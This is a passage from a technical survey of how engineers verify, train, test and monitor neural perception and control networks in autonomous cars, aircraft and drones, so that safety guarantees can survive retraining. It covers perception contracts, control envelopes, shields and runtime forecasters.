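| Samples that conform to the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs in the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Estimates that conform during those runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe runs in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The method separated good conditions from bad ones well. But the correctness proof assumes that every estimate conforms, and about 410 of the 30,000 estimates during the landings did not. This averages 14 per landing, so the proof does not strictly cover a typical landing. In one landing the aircraft left the region calculated in the proof, though it still met the requirement. All 30 landings were safe, but that result is also compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

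The map of acceptable conditions is specific to this perception system. The algorithm removed most of the dim conditions, but it also removed a patch of near-normal brightness where the sun's glare hid the runway points from the network. In some dim conditions, light from the same direction made up for the darkness. A network retrained on images with glare might handle it but fail in other conditions. In this way the map resembles H(m), the set of hazardous scenarios for one network, more than K, the set of all hazardous combinations.

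*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a newer version of the landing study, proves more about the aircraft's motion. It uses a function V that measures how far the aircraft has departed from its planned path. The correctness condition requires V to keep falling, for every permitted estimate, until the aircraft is close to the path (within 3.6 m in the landing study). This makes the aircraft return to its path, whereas an invariant set only keeps the deviation from growing too large. The researchers found such contracts for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with altered light and snow. As before, they fitted the sets of permitted estimates to one perception system's output, so the contract is no more independent of the network.

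### What happens when perception changes

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) reports an experiment that comes close to retraining. An inverse perception contract maps an estimate to a set that should contain the true value. This direction suits a vehicle in operation, which has the estimate but not the true value.

Their four-rotor drone uses a camera to find a landing pad. It may switch off its motors only inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high above the pad. The researchers trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements to produce an ellipsoid around the likely true position. The drone lands if the ellipsoid fits inside the box, and otherwise moves and measures again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, but failed in 9 of 10 when it treated each estimate as almost exact.

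The main source of error was a delay between the camera images and the system that tracked the quadcopter. The researchers could lengthen this delay by setting the camera software to store more images before passing them on. They trained the contract with a buffer of one image, then tested it unchanged with larger buffers.

| Images in the buffer | True position outside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% |
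| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

The perception program kept the same task and output format, but the contract's error rate rose almost sixtyfold. Each test used only about 300 measurements, so the lower rates are based on a handful of misses, but the trend is clear. The experiment changed a camera setting, and the program used conventional image processing to locate the pad. The result therefore shows how badly a closely fitted contract can fail after a change in perception, but not how large a change retraining usually causes.

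### Proofs with error rates

TaxiNet violates its assumption and the landing system violates its contract, so engineers also need to know how likely an accident is when a network does not fully meet its requirements. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates this probability by combining a model of the system with a table of one network's errors.

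The model contains the controller g and the aircraft's motion f, again with positions in bands. The table gives α(y | s), the share of images from true state s for which the network's estimate is y. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is then

P(s, s′) = the sum of α(y | s) over all estimates y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′

A program uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the aircraft goes too far off course. Watson and colleagues made separate tables for bright and dark images, because TaxiNet put the heading in the right band for 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. The results below are for 40 steps, with at least a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft starts near the centreline and heading roughly straight.

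| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |

A single table for all the images gave 30.7 per cent, which hides the difference between day and night.

The analysis of each lighting condition can be reused in any order. If a stretch of 20 steps has an error probability of at most ε, and the aircraft ends it in a condition at least as good as the one required at the start, then k such stretches have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues proved this for ε = 1 per cent in bright light, so ten stretches have an error probability of at most 9.6 per cent.

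After retraining, engineers can keep f and g but have to count the new network's errors and recalculate the probabilities. The counting needs only labelled images, not closed-loop runs, and the calculation took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet. Unlike a weakest assumption, the old probabilities don't give engineers a limit to test a new network against.

The method assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the band and the lighting. Real errors can persist, as they did beside the painted marking in Chakraborty and Bansal's tests. A table that averages over the whole runway would represent these as occasional, unconnected errors and could badly underestimate the danger at that spot. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are so simplified.

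Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, replace the error table with limits on the size of the errors. In the simplest form of their statistical technique, engineers make 99 test runs and note the largest error in each. The largest error in a new run then has at least a 95 per cent probability of being no greater than the 95th smallest of these values. Because errors depend on the system's state, they set separate limits for different regions of the state space. They then calculate every state that the system could reach with errors inside the limits. For a simulated car climbing a hill and a small racing car, these limits gave a much narrower range of possible states than limits that depend on time.

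The test runs have to resemble the new run, and after retraining they no longer do, so engineers would need fresh runs to set new limits. If the new limit in each region were no larger than the old one, the old calculation of reachable states would still hold. The old limits would then work as a contract, though they were fitted to the old network.

### Proving safety for a range of error rates

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a proof with error rates that could remain valid when the network changes. It uses an interval for the probability of each error instead of a single value. For example, if 5 of 100 estimates at some position are wrong in a particular way, a 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. A program then finds the lowest probability of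 a safe run across all combinations of rates within the intervals. The result holds for every perception system whose error rates fall within them, whatever network it contains.

A separate calculation uses new data to estimate the probability that the current error rates lie within the intervals. In the example, a rate of 8 per cent would fit and one of 20 per cent would not. Engineers can thus prove safety once and repeat only this calculation. Peper and colleagues designed and tested it for a change of environment, with the network unchanged. It would work the same way for a retrained network, since it uses only true states and estimates, but they did not try this.

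For that purpose, they would need to summarise the comparison differently. They calculate a confidence for each position and report the median, because positions with little data would otherwise lower the result. The median can stay high while the error rates in almost half of the positions move far outside their intervals. After retraining, those positions could include every one near the edge of the taxiway.

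## How can requirements on a control network be derived by proof?

Perception contracts restrict a network's estimates. When a network instead chooses actions, such as how hard a car should brake, engineers can restrict those actions directly. A control envelope specifies every action proved safe in each state, and the controller may choose any of them.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a deliberately simple car. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds, and the car's position p must stay above zero. The envelope permits every velocity for which

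p + Tv > 0

If the car is at 10 m and T is 2 seconds, the controller may choose any velocity above −5 m/s. It can use that freedom to save fuel or make the ride smoother. The rule doesn't depend on how the controller makes its choice.

### Proofs for unlimited time

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for proving statements about programs that interact with continuous motion. A safety statement in dL usually has the form

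start → [(control; motion)*] safe

In each round, the controller acts, and the vehicle then moves according to its differential equations until the controller acts again. The star stands for any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The full statement means that a system that begins in a suitable state is safe after any number of rounds, whichever permitted actions the controller takes.

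To prove that the system is safe, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, guarantees safety and stays true after each round. Because every round preserves the invariant, engineers only have to reason about one round to get a result that holds for trips of any length. Proofs from tools such as Verisig and NNV cover only a fixed period.

### From an envelope to a test for networks

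*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) transfers such proofs to neural networks with a method called VerSAILLE. In the paper's main example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap between the cars is p, its rate of change is v (negative when the gap is closing), and the rate of change of v is a, so full braking is a = B. The method has three steps.

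**1. Prove an envelope safe.** The invariant is p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B), which means that the gap is always large enough for full braking to prevent a collision. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits another value of a only if

p + Tv + ½T²a > (v + Ta)²/(2B)

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the gap then needed for full braking. Another condition covers cases where the gap is smallest partway through the T seconds.

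In the second step, a procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a monitor formula, an arithmetic formula about the current state and the proposed action. The envelope permits any action that satisfies the formula.

**3. Check the network.** A verification program looks for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's action breaks the formula. If no such state exists, the system is safe with this network however long it runs, because it starts inside the invariant and every action the network takes keeps it there.

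Teuber and colleagues set B to 100 and T to 0.1 seconds. In metres and seconds, this braking would be about ten times as strong as gravity, so the example is a test problem rather than a realistic car. Suppose the gap is 5 and is closing at 25. Full braking needs a gap of 3.125, so the invariant holds. If the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5, which is less than 3.125, so the formula rules out coasting. The network must output a value of a above about 21.6.

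The first two steps involve no network, so Teuber and colleagues analyse the car's motion once and reuse the formulas after retraining. Only the third step has to be repeated. In the safety argument, the first two steps establish the first premise and the third step establishes the second. A program can check the second premise for every possible input because this network's inputs are two numbers. With camera images as inputs, engineers can only test that premise.

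A safe network can still violate the envelope. In the example, a controller that made a decision every 0.05 seconds could coast and then brake in time, because the gap would still be 3.75. The formula rules this out because the proof allows up to 0.1 seconds between decisions.

### Checking curved conditions with linear tools

The third step is hard because the formula contains squared terms. Fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a simple standard form. More general solvers accept the formula but have difficulty with the network. Teuber and colleagues tried six of these solvers on a car-following network with 256 units, and none produced an answer within 12 hours.

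Their own procedure, Mosaic, makes the linear verifiers usable:

1. Enclose each curve in the formula between straight-line pieces.
2. Divide the possible inputs into tiles that don't overlap. For each tile, collect all the unsafe outputs into one question and give it to a linear verifier.
3. Check every reported counterexample against the exact formula.

The last step removes false alarms. In the car-following example, the edge of the invariant is the curve p = v²/200. At a closing speed of 20, the true edge is at a gap of 2, but a straight line that touches the curve at a speed of 25 puts it at 1.875. A linear verifier using that line might report an unsafe action at a gap of 1.9, which is outside the invariant, so the proof doesn't need to cover it.

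The exact check is practical because each unit in the network is a ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. The inputs therefore fall into regions where the whole network acts as a single linear function, and the solver can use that function instead of the network's hundreds of units. Mosaic reports a network as unsafe only if a real counterexample exists, and it can list all the regions that contain one.

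The tiles also save a lot of work. For one of the aircraft networks described below, writing out every case separately could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 questions.

### Cars, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues trained two car-following networks, one with two layers of 64 units and the other with four such layers. Each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds on a laptop processor. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs. One simulated crash resulted from a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, where the formula requires braking.

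They then trained this network further, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, it satisfied the formula everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1, which a simple emergency brake could cover. Checking the retrained network took between 70 and 277 seconds, depending on the settings, and needed no new proof about the car. This is direct evidence that a network-independent description can be reused after retraining, although only for a small network and a simple problem.

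For comparison, they tried four tools that analyse the closed loop for a fixed period. Only one, NNV, proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds, starting from 0.009 per cent of the states that Mosaic had covered.

The largest case was a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six layers of 45 units and chooses among nine pieces of advice, with a separate network for each previous piece of advice. The envelope came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, so the first step was already done. The table gives the results when the other aircraft flies level.

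| Previous advice | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
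| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the network told the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The number of regions doesn't measure how much of the input space is unsafe, because regions differ in size. The two "safe" verdicts also leave out the output "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

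Testing may not be enough to show that a control network is safe. One network steered an airship around obstacles in random wind for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the analysis found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were too rare to appear in the test.

Prebet and colleagues found a similar problem in highway driving. Their proof allows the car in front to brake or accelerate at any time, within limits. They checked two networks against it, each of which chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. The first failed in 14,917 regions. For the second, they made emergency stops by other cars more common in training and reduced the network to two layers of 16 units. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car, but the verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations started from these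 regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. (In 40 of them, the car would have crashed even with an emergency stop, because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse.)

### Finding an envelope

VerSAILLE starts from an envelope, and designing one takes skill. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) automated much of this work in *CESAR*. Engineers supply the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety requirement, and the program computes when each action is safe.

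One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The program first looks for states from which one fallback action, here braking, keeps the train safe forever. With position p, speed v and braking rate B, these are the states where

e − p > v²/(2B)

It then permits acceleration at rate A if the train will still satisfy this condition at the next decision, at most T seconds later:

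e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

For a train at 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 1 s, the first limit is 200 m and the second is about 230 m. The train has to brake at any distance between the two. In harder problems, the program lets the fallback switch between actions a limited number of times.

It solved eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X confirmed every solution. Six of the envelopes were optimal, meaning that no other safe envelope covers more states or permits more actions in them. An optimal envelope works much like a weakest assumption, because it avoids rejecting networks unnecessarily. The algebra is the main obstacle to larger problems, because the computation it requires grows extremely fast with the complexity of the formulas.

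*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more complicated interactions with an environment that works against the controller, and to goals that the system must eventually reach. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) instead has a language model propose a safe strategy in words, to be translated later into formal constraints.

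Engineers can also derive a requirement from a conventional controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts with a controller designed to tolerate errors up to a certain size in its own commands. A network can safely replace this controller if their commands never differ by more than that size. This limit also survives retraining, but it is stricter than an envelope because the network has to imitate one particular controller.

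### What the proofs assume

The car-following proof assumes that the network receives the true gap and speed. Suppose the true gap is 5, closing at 25, but a sensor reports a gap of 6. The formula permits coasting at 6, because the gap would still be 3.5 after 0.1 seconds. If the network coasts, it satisfies the formula for the reported gap, but the true gap shrinks to 2.5, and even full braking can no longer prevent a crash.

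One remedy is to permit only actions that are safe for every true state compatible with the measurement. A perception contract could supply the range of possible errors. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) model such errors in the proof as a game between two players. One chooses the control actions, and the other disturbs the sensing, command execution and the network's arithmetic. The arithmetic matters because the original proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them.

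Other researchers include the uncertainty in an analysis of a particular network. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) calculates the reachable states when a neural controller starts from an estimate with bounded error. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a second network to imitate the camera for networks that steer directly from images, and considers safety over a fixed number of steps. Engineers would have to repeat both analyses after retraining.

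The equations of motion must also be right. Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" command in their simulator's default settings could make the car speed up. The command lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s and accelerates. Their proof assumed that braking slows the car, so they had to change the simulator's settings and train new networks.

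Network size is a further limit. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units, and networks that process camera images are usually far larger. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Their theory covers many types of network, but Mosaic handles only piecewise linear ones, and the current program supports only ReLU networks.

### Shielding

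If a network is too large to verify, engineers can apply the monitor formula while the system is running. A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action the envelope doesn't permit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires a shield to leave permitted actions unchanged. With a shield, safety requires no proof about the network, so retraining doesn't affect the guarantee.

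Prebet and colleagues tested two versions on their first highway network. One replaced forbidden actions with a fixed fallback, and the other chose the permitted action that the network ranked highest. The tests used 1,000 runs behind a car that braked hard, all starting in states from which a crash was avoidable. The network alone crashed in 99.6 per cent of the runs. It never crashed with either version, and both raised its average score for driving performance from 5.4 to 16.5.

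A shield still depends on accurate measurements and correct equations. The simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the range in the proof. These would have switched off the second version, so Prebet and colleagues had to widen its limits. Engineers who don't know the equations can estimate the system's behaviour from data, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a shield can fail if it relies on a single estimate of each probability.

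When a network is small enough, verification finds unsafe decisions before the system is in use, and it works even for systems without an obvious fallback action. A shield lets engineers deploy a retrained network without repeating any proof, but they won't know how often the shield will have to intervene until they run the new network.

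## How is a new network trained, tested and monitored against the description?

Once engineers have described the hazardous combinations for a system, they can use the description to train a replacement network, test it before release and monitor it in service.

### Training with a risk function

Ordinary training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. On the wet road, it penalises a 3 m underestimate of the distance as much as a 3 m overestimate, although only the overestimate makes the car brake too late. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty for the harm that an error would do in the closed loop.

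They calculate this harm before they train the network, by putting an assumed error model in its place. The model gives the probability of each error ε when the true state is s. The controller receives the false state s + ε and chooses an action, the system moves to its next state, and the model supplies the next error. The risk function scores an error by the costs that follow it:

ρ(s, ε) = average of the worst 1 − α share of possible future costs, after error ε in state s

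The engineers choose α between 0 and 1. Suppose ten futures are equally likely, eight with a cost of 0 and the other two with costs of 2 and 6. With α = 0, the risk is the average over all ten, 0.8. With α = 0.8, the risk is the average over only the worst fifth, 4. A higher α is a precaution, because the real network's errors will differ from the assumed ones.

The risk-sensitive loss adds this score to the ordinary loss L:

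L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ŝ is the network's estimate, so ŝ − s is its error, and λ sets how much the risk counts.

Corso and colleagues first tried the loss on a simulated pendulum, which a motor must keep within 45 degrees of upright using camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and is momentarily still. If the network estimates 0.4 radians, the motor still pushes the pendulum back towards upright, but if it estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum starts to fall. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so an ordinary squared-error loss penalises them equally, but the second has a much higher risk score.

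The researchers trained networks on 10,000 noisy images and measured how long each kept the pendulum upright, up to a maximum of 500 steps. The average was 234 steps with the ordinary loss and between 473 and 492 with the risk-sensitive loss at four of the five values of α. The most pessimistic value gave only 391. If the calculation always assumes the worst later errors, it predicts that the pendulum will fall whatever the network does now, so the loss does little to reward a good estimate.

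The risk function can also show where to collect training data. Corso and colleagues give each state the weight

w(s) = (highest risk of any error in s) − (risk of no error in s)

The weight is high where a mistake would change the outcome, and low where the pendulum is safe anyway or bound to fall. With only 50 training images, choosing them by weight raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500 at the best value of α. The other values of α gave averages between 273 and 438 steps. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

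### Fewer near-collisions at the same accuracy

In the main experiment, a network finds other aircraft in camera images so that a controller can order a climb or descent. The researchers simulated 1,000 encounters that would each end in a near-collision if neither aircraft reacted. They defined a near-collision as passing within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically. The risk-sensitive loss alone reduced near-collisions slightly, choosing the training images by weight reduced them by 33 per cent, and doing both reduced them by 37 per cent.

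The networks hardly improved by the usual measures. On a separate set of images, the original network found 38 per cent of the aircraft and the one trained with both methods found 39 per cent. The share of detections that were correct rose from 78 to 79 per cent. The gain must therefore have come mostly from finding aircraft when there was just enough time left to avoid them. The researchers used retraining to move errors out of hazardous situations, although it can also do the reverse, as the negative flips showed.

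### What depends on the assumed errors

The controller and the laws of motion determine how a single error affects the next state, so this part of the risk function remains valid after retraining. The risk function also depends on later errors, which come from an assumed model. For the pendulum, Corso and colleagues chose a bell-shaped distribution by hand, with larger errors for speed than for angle because their original network estimated speed less accurately. For the aircraft, they ran the original network on 10,000 images and fitted the model to its errors. The risk function therefore describes the consequences of a new network's error assuming that the new network's later errors resemble the old network's.

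Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each error is independent of earlier ones, which limits its use with perception systems that filter estimates over time. The original network missed 62 per cent of the aircraft in the test images. If each miss were independent, it would miss three times in a row only 24 per cent of the time, so one miss would often do no harm. But a network that misses an aircraft against a bright cloud may go on missing it until it is too late. The risk function would then understate the danger of the first miss.

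Updating the risk function for the aircraft took under 10 seconds, compared with about 11 hours to train a network. Engineers could measure the new network's errors, recalculate the risks and train again, although this cycle is not guaranteed to converge. Corso and colleagues state that their method gives no safety guarantee and that the resulting networks still need testing.

A proved requirement could guide training without any assumption about later errors. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* suggests, as future work, training the taxiing network to satisfy the local rules derived from the weakest assumption. Training would then not penalize an estimate in the wrong band if the rule permits it, which would leave the network more freedom to avoid the dangerous errors.

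### What a conformance test can show

Nobody can prove that a camera network stays within the permitted behaviours, so engineers have to test it. Suppose each test run has the same probability p of containing a violation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

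After 300 runs without a violation, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent. They need about 3,000 such runs to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. If there is one violation in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 470 runs to show a rate below 1 per cent. They have to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the bound looks good enough makes it unreliable.

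The bound also applies to accidents, provided that the description contains every hazardous combination.

The runs must be independent. Successive images from one landing show nearly the same view in the same weather, so the 30,000 estimates from the 30 simulated landings described earlier count as only 30 tests.

The tests must also be new. If engineers find ten failures, train the network on them and then repeat the same tests, a clean result may only show that the network has learned those ten cases. Choosing between networks causes a similar problem. A network with a violation rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If engineers train 20 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent, and they might release that one believing its rate is below 1 per cent. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set of runs avoids this.

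Finally, the runs have to represent the conditions of use. Three hundred runs in daylight give no bound for the night. Even a representative sample can include too few runs in rare conditions to give a tight bound. If 5 per cent of journeys are on wet roads, 300 random runs include only about 15 wet ones, and the bound for wet roads is 18 per cent. The description shows that the car tolerates the smallest errors on wet roads, so engineers can make 300 additional runs there and then weight the wet and dry results by how often each kind of road occurs.

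As with road tests, establishing very low rates after every retraining would take too many runs, which is one reason to keep checking the network in service.

### One monitor for two networks

The weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft can serve as a runtime monitor. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* uses the version of the assumption that refers only to estimates. The monitor tracks where the earlier estimates have led the aircraft and stops the system when the next estimate would be unsafe.

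For example, the aircraft might start on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. If the network wrongly estimates that it points left, the controller turns right. The monitor allows this because the aircraft can still recover. The aircraft is now in the right-hand band and points right, so it has to turn left. The monitor stops the aircraft if the next estimate is one of the 26 per cent that break the local rule.

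The researchers ran this monitor with two versions of TaxiNet in a probabilistic model. A model-checking program confirmed that the monitored aircraft never broke either safety requirement. But on a long enough run, both versions are almost certain to break the assumption, and the monitor then stops the aircraft.

The paper shows the probability of a stop only as curves, but readers can recalculate the curves for the coarsest model from the error rates listed for one network.

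| Estimates so far | Probability that the monitor has stopped the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | about 75% |

In the model, a different network changes how often the aircraft stops but not whether it stays on the taxiway. An airline could hardly use a monitor that stops half its aircraft within ten estimates, even if it is safe. Some of those stops would be unnecessary on a real taxiway, because the coarse model treats all positions within a band as the same.

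### When a guarantee survives a new network

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when a monitor's guarantee holds for any network that proposes actions. A common design tests each proposed action separately. Suppose the test wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. If the test results are independent and a planner proposes another unsafe action after each rejection, the chance that one is accepted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, within ten tries and 92 per cent within fifty. This can happen even if the planner was not designed to evade the monitor. A retrained network that makes more varied proposals could therefore be more dangerous behind the same monitor.

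In the design that Wan and colleagues recommend, the monitor fixes the whole set of permitted actions before the network proposes anything. The network may choose any action in the set, and otherwise a fallback takes over. They prove that over T steps

P(violation) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T + η

where a_t limits the probability that the set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η limits the probability that the underlying safety analysis fails. If each a_t is 0.00001 and η is 0.001, the bound for 1,000 steps is 1.1 per cent. It stays the same even if someone swaps the network in the middle of a run.

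The permitted set still depends on an estimate of the system's state. If a perception network produces that estimate, retraining that network can change every a_t. The theorem therefore covers replacing a network that chooses actions, but not one that the monitor relies on.

### Forecasting a violation

Sharifi and colleagues (2024) train a second neural network to forecast the safety score, such as the aircraft's distance from the centreline minus 5 m, rather than deriving a monitor from a model of the system as above. The forecaster receives the scenario, the monitored network's recent outputs and the recent scores. It doesn't need the monitored network's weights or training data, so it suits companies that buy their perception software from a supplier.

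The forecaster predicts a range of possible scores for each of the next three seconds. Suppose the median forecasts are −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1 m, while the 99.5th percentiles are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 m. A monitor that uses the 99.5th percentile raises an alarm because two of those values are above zero, while one that uses the median does not.

The researchers tested four kinds of forecaster on two systems. The first was TinyTaxiNet, a small open-source relative of TaxiNet, with 1,996 simulated taxiing runs of about 200 seconds each. The second was Dave-2, a network that steers a car, with 175 short stretches of simulated driving in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The table gives the results for the best forecaster overall, a Temporal Fusion Transformer.

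| Requirement | Forecast used | Missed violations | False alarms | Violations caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the line | Median | 729 | 348 | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft within 5 m of the line | 99.5th percentile | 17 | 4,026 | Almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | Median | 867 | 345 | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 99.5th percentile | 154 | 4,809 | 93.2% | 30.8% |
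| Car within 5 m of the lane's centre | Median | 56 | 13 | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| Car within 5 m of the lane's centre | 99.5th percentile | 2 | 97 | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The first two rows probably make the monitor look better than it is. If 729 misses are 1.5 per cent of the violations, there were about 49,000 violating forecasts, or 47 for each of the roughly 1,040 runs that contained any. The test part of a run lasted only about 40 seconds, with one forecast a second, so in most of these runs the aircraft must have been beyond the limit nearly the whole time. This fits the researchers' remark that the aircraft often followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one. The forecaster receives the current distance, so it can easily predict that such a violation will continue.

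The heading results better show how well the monitor warns in advance, because each affected run had only about five violating forecasts. At the cautious setting, the monitor caught 93 per cent of these forecasts, but seven in ten of its alarms were false.

The forecaster is fast enough to be practical, taking about 2 milliseconds per forecast on a data-centre graphics processor. Even the best forecaster did worse when forecasting 12 seconds ahead instead of 3.

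### Does the forecaster need retraining too?

Sharifi and colleagues used one monitored network per system, so their results don't show how the forecaster would perform after that network changed. They trained the forecaster on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the last fifth, so the test data came from the same scenarios and the same network as the training data.

The forecaster will probably lose some accuracy when the monitored network is replaced, because forecasting the next three seconds requires predicting what the monitored network will do. Suppose the old network tended to follow the imaginary line for minutes once it had found it. The forecaster would learn that one badly wrong estimate means a long departure from the centreline. If the new network recovers after one bad image, the same forecast would be a false alarm. A new network that swerves suddenly might also cause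 violations without any of the warning signs the forecaster has learned to recognise.

Engineers could measure this by keeping the forecaster fixed, running the new network in fresh scenarios and counting the misses and false alarms. If the results are poor, they can retrain the forecaster on those runs. The forecaster would depend less on one network if they trained it on outputs from many networks, or on the invented outputs of a search such as MLCSHE. Sharifi and colleagues plan to investigate whether MLCSHE can reduce the data needed to train the monitor.

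*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) describes the same choice for systems that steer from images. A predictor that learns from images alone fits one controller. A predictor that also receives the actions can learn from several controllers at once, which makes it more widely usable but somewhat less accurate. The forecaster of Sharifi and colleagues already receives the network's outputs, so it could easily be trained on data from several networks. Longer forecasts would still be a problem. A follow-up, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), reports that prediction errors build up and conditions change, which makes the estimated risks unreliable.

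The forecaster also needs the true safety score during operation. An aircraft can measure its distance from the centreline by satellite positioning, and a car can measure the gap ahead by radar. Without an independent measurement like these, the score would have to come from the network being monitored.

### Correcting estimates instead of stopping

A monitor can correct the network's estimate rather than stop the vehicle. Miao and colleagues' method does this before the estimate reaches the controller. Like the drone's inverse perception contract, it turns each estimate into a set of possible true states. The controller acts as if the most dangerous of these were the real one. If a car's network estimates 20 m to the vehicle in front and the true distance could be anything from 14 to 22 m, the controller acts on 14 m.

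The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator with a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect estimates, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and caused no failure in the other nine. It lengthened the journeys by an average of only 2.8 per cent, so it did not achieve safety by making the car drive very slowly.

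In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was logged outside the predicted set at least once. The safety proof requires the set to contain the true state every time. The researchers had trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to produce the sets, but on separate test data the sets contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. If such misses were independent, a run of 50 estimates would have only a 1 per cent chance of containing none. The correction still worked in 33 scenarios, which suggests that many misses were harmless or came close together.

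With the same perception networks and the same correction, the correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. A conformance rate for single estimates is therefore a poor predictor of how often the whole system will fail.

After retraining, engineers could keep the safe region, the controller and the ranking of states by danger. They would have to relearn the sets of possible states, because these sets describe the errors of one perception system. The drone experiment with delayed images showed how quickly such closely fitted sets can go wrong.

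### Missed hazards and needless interventions

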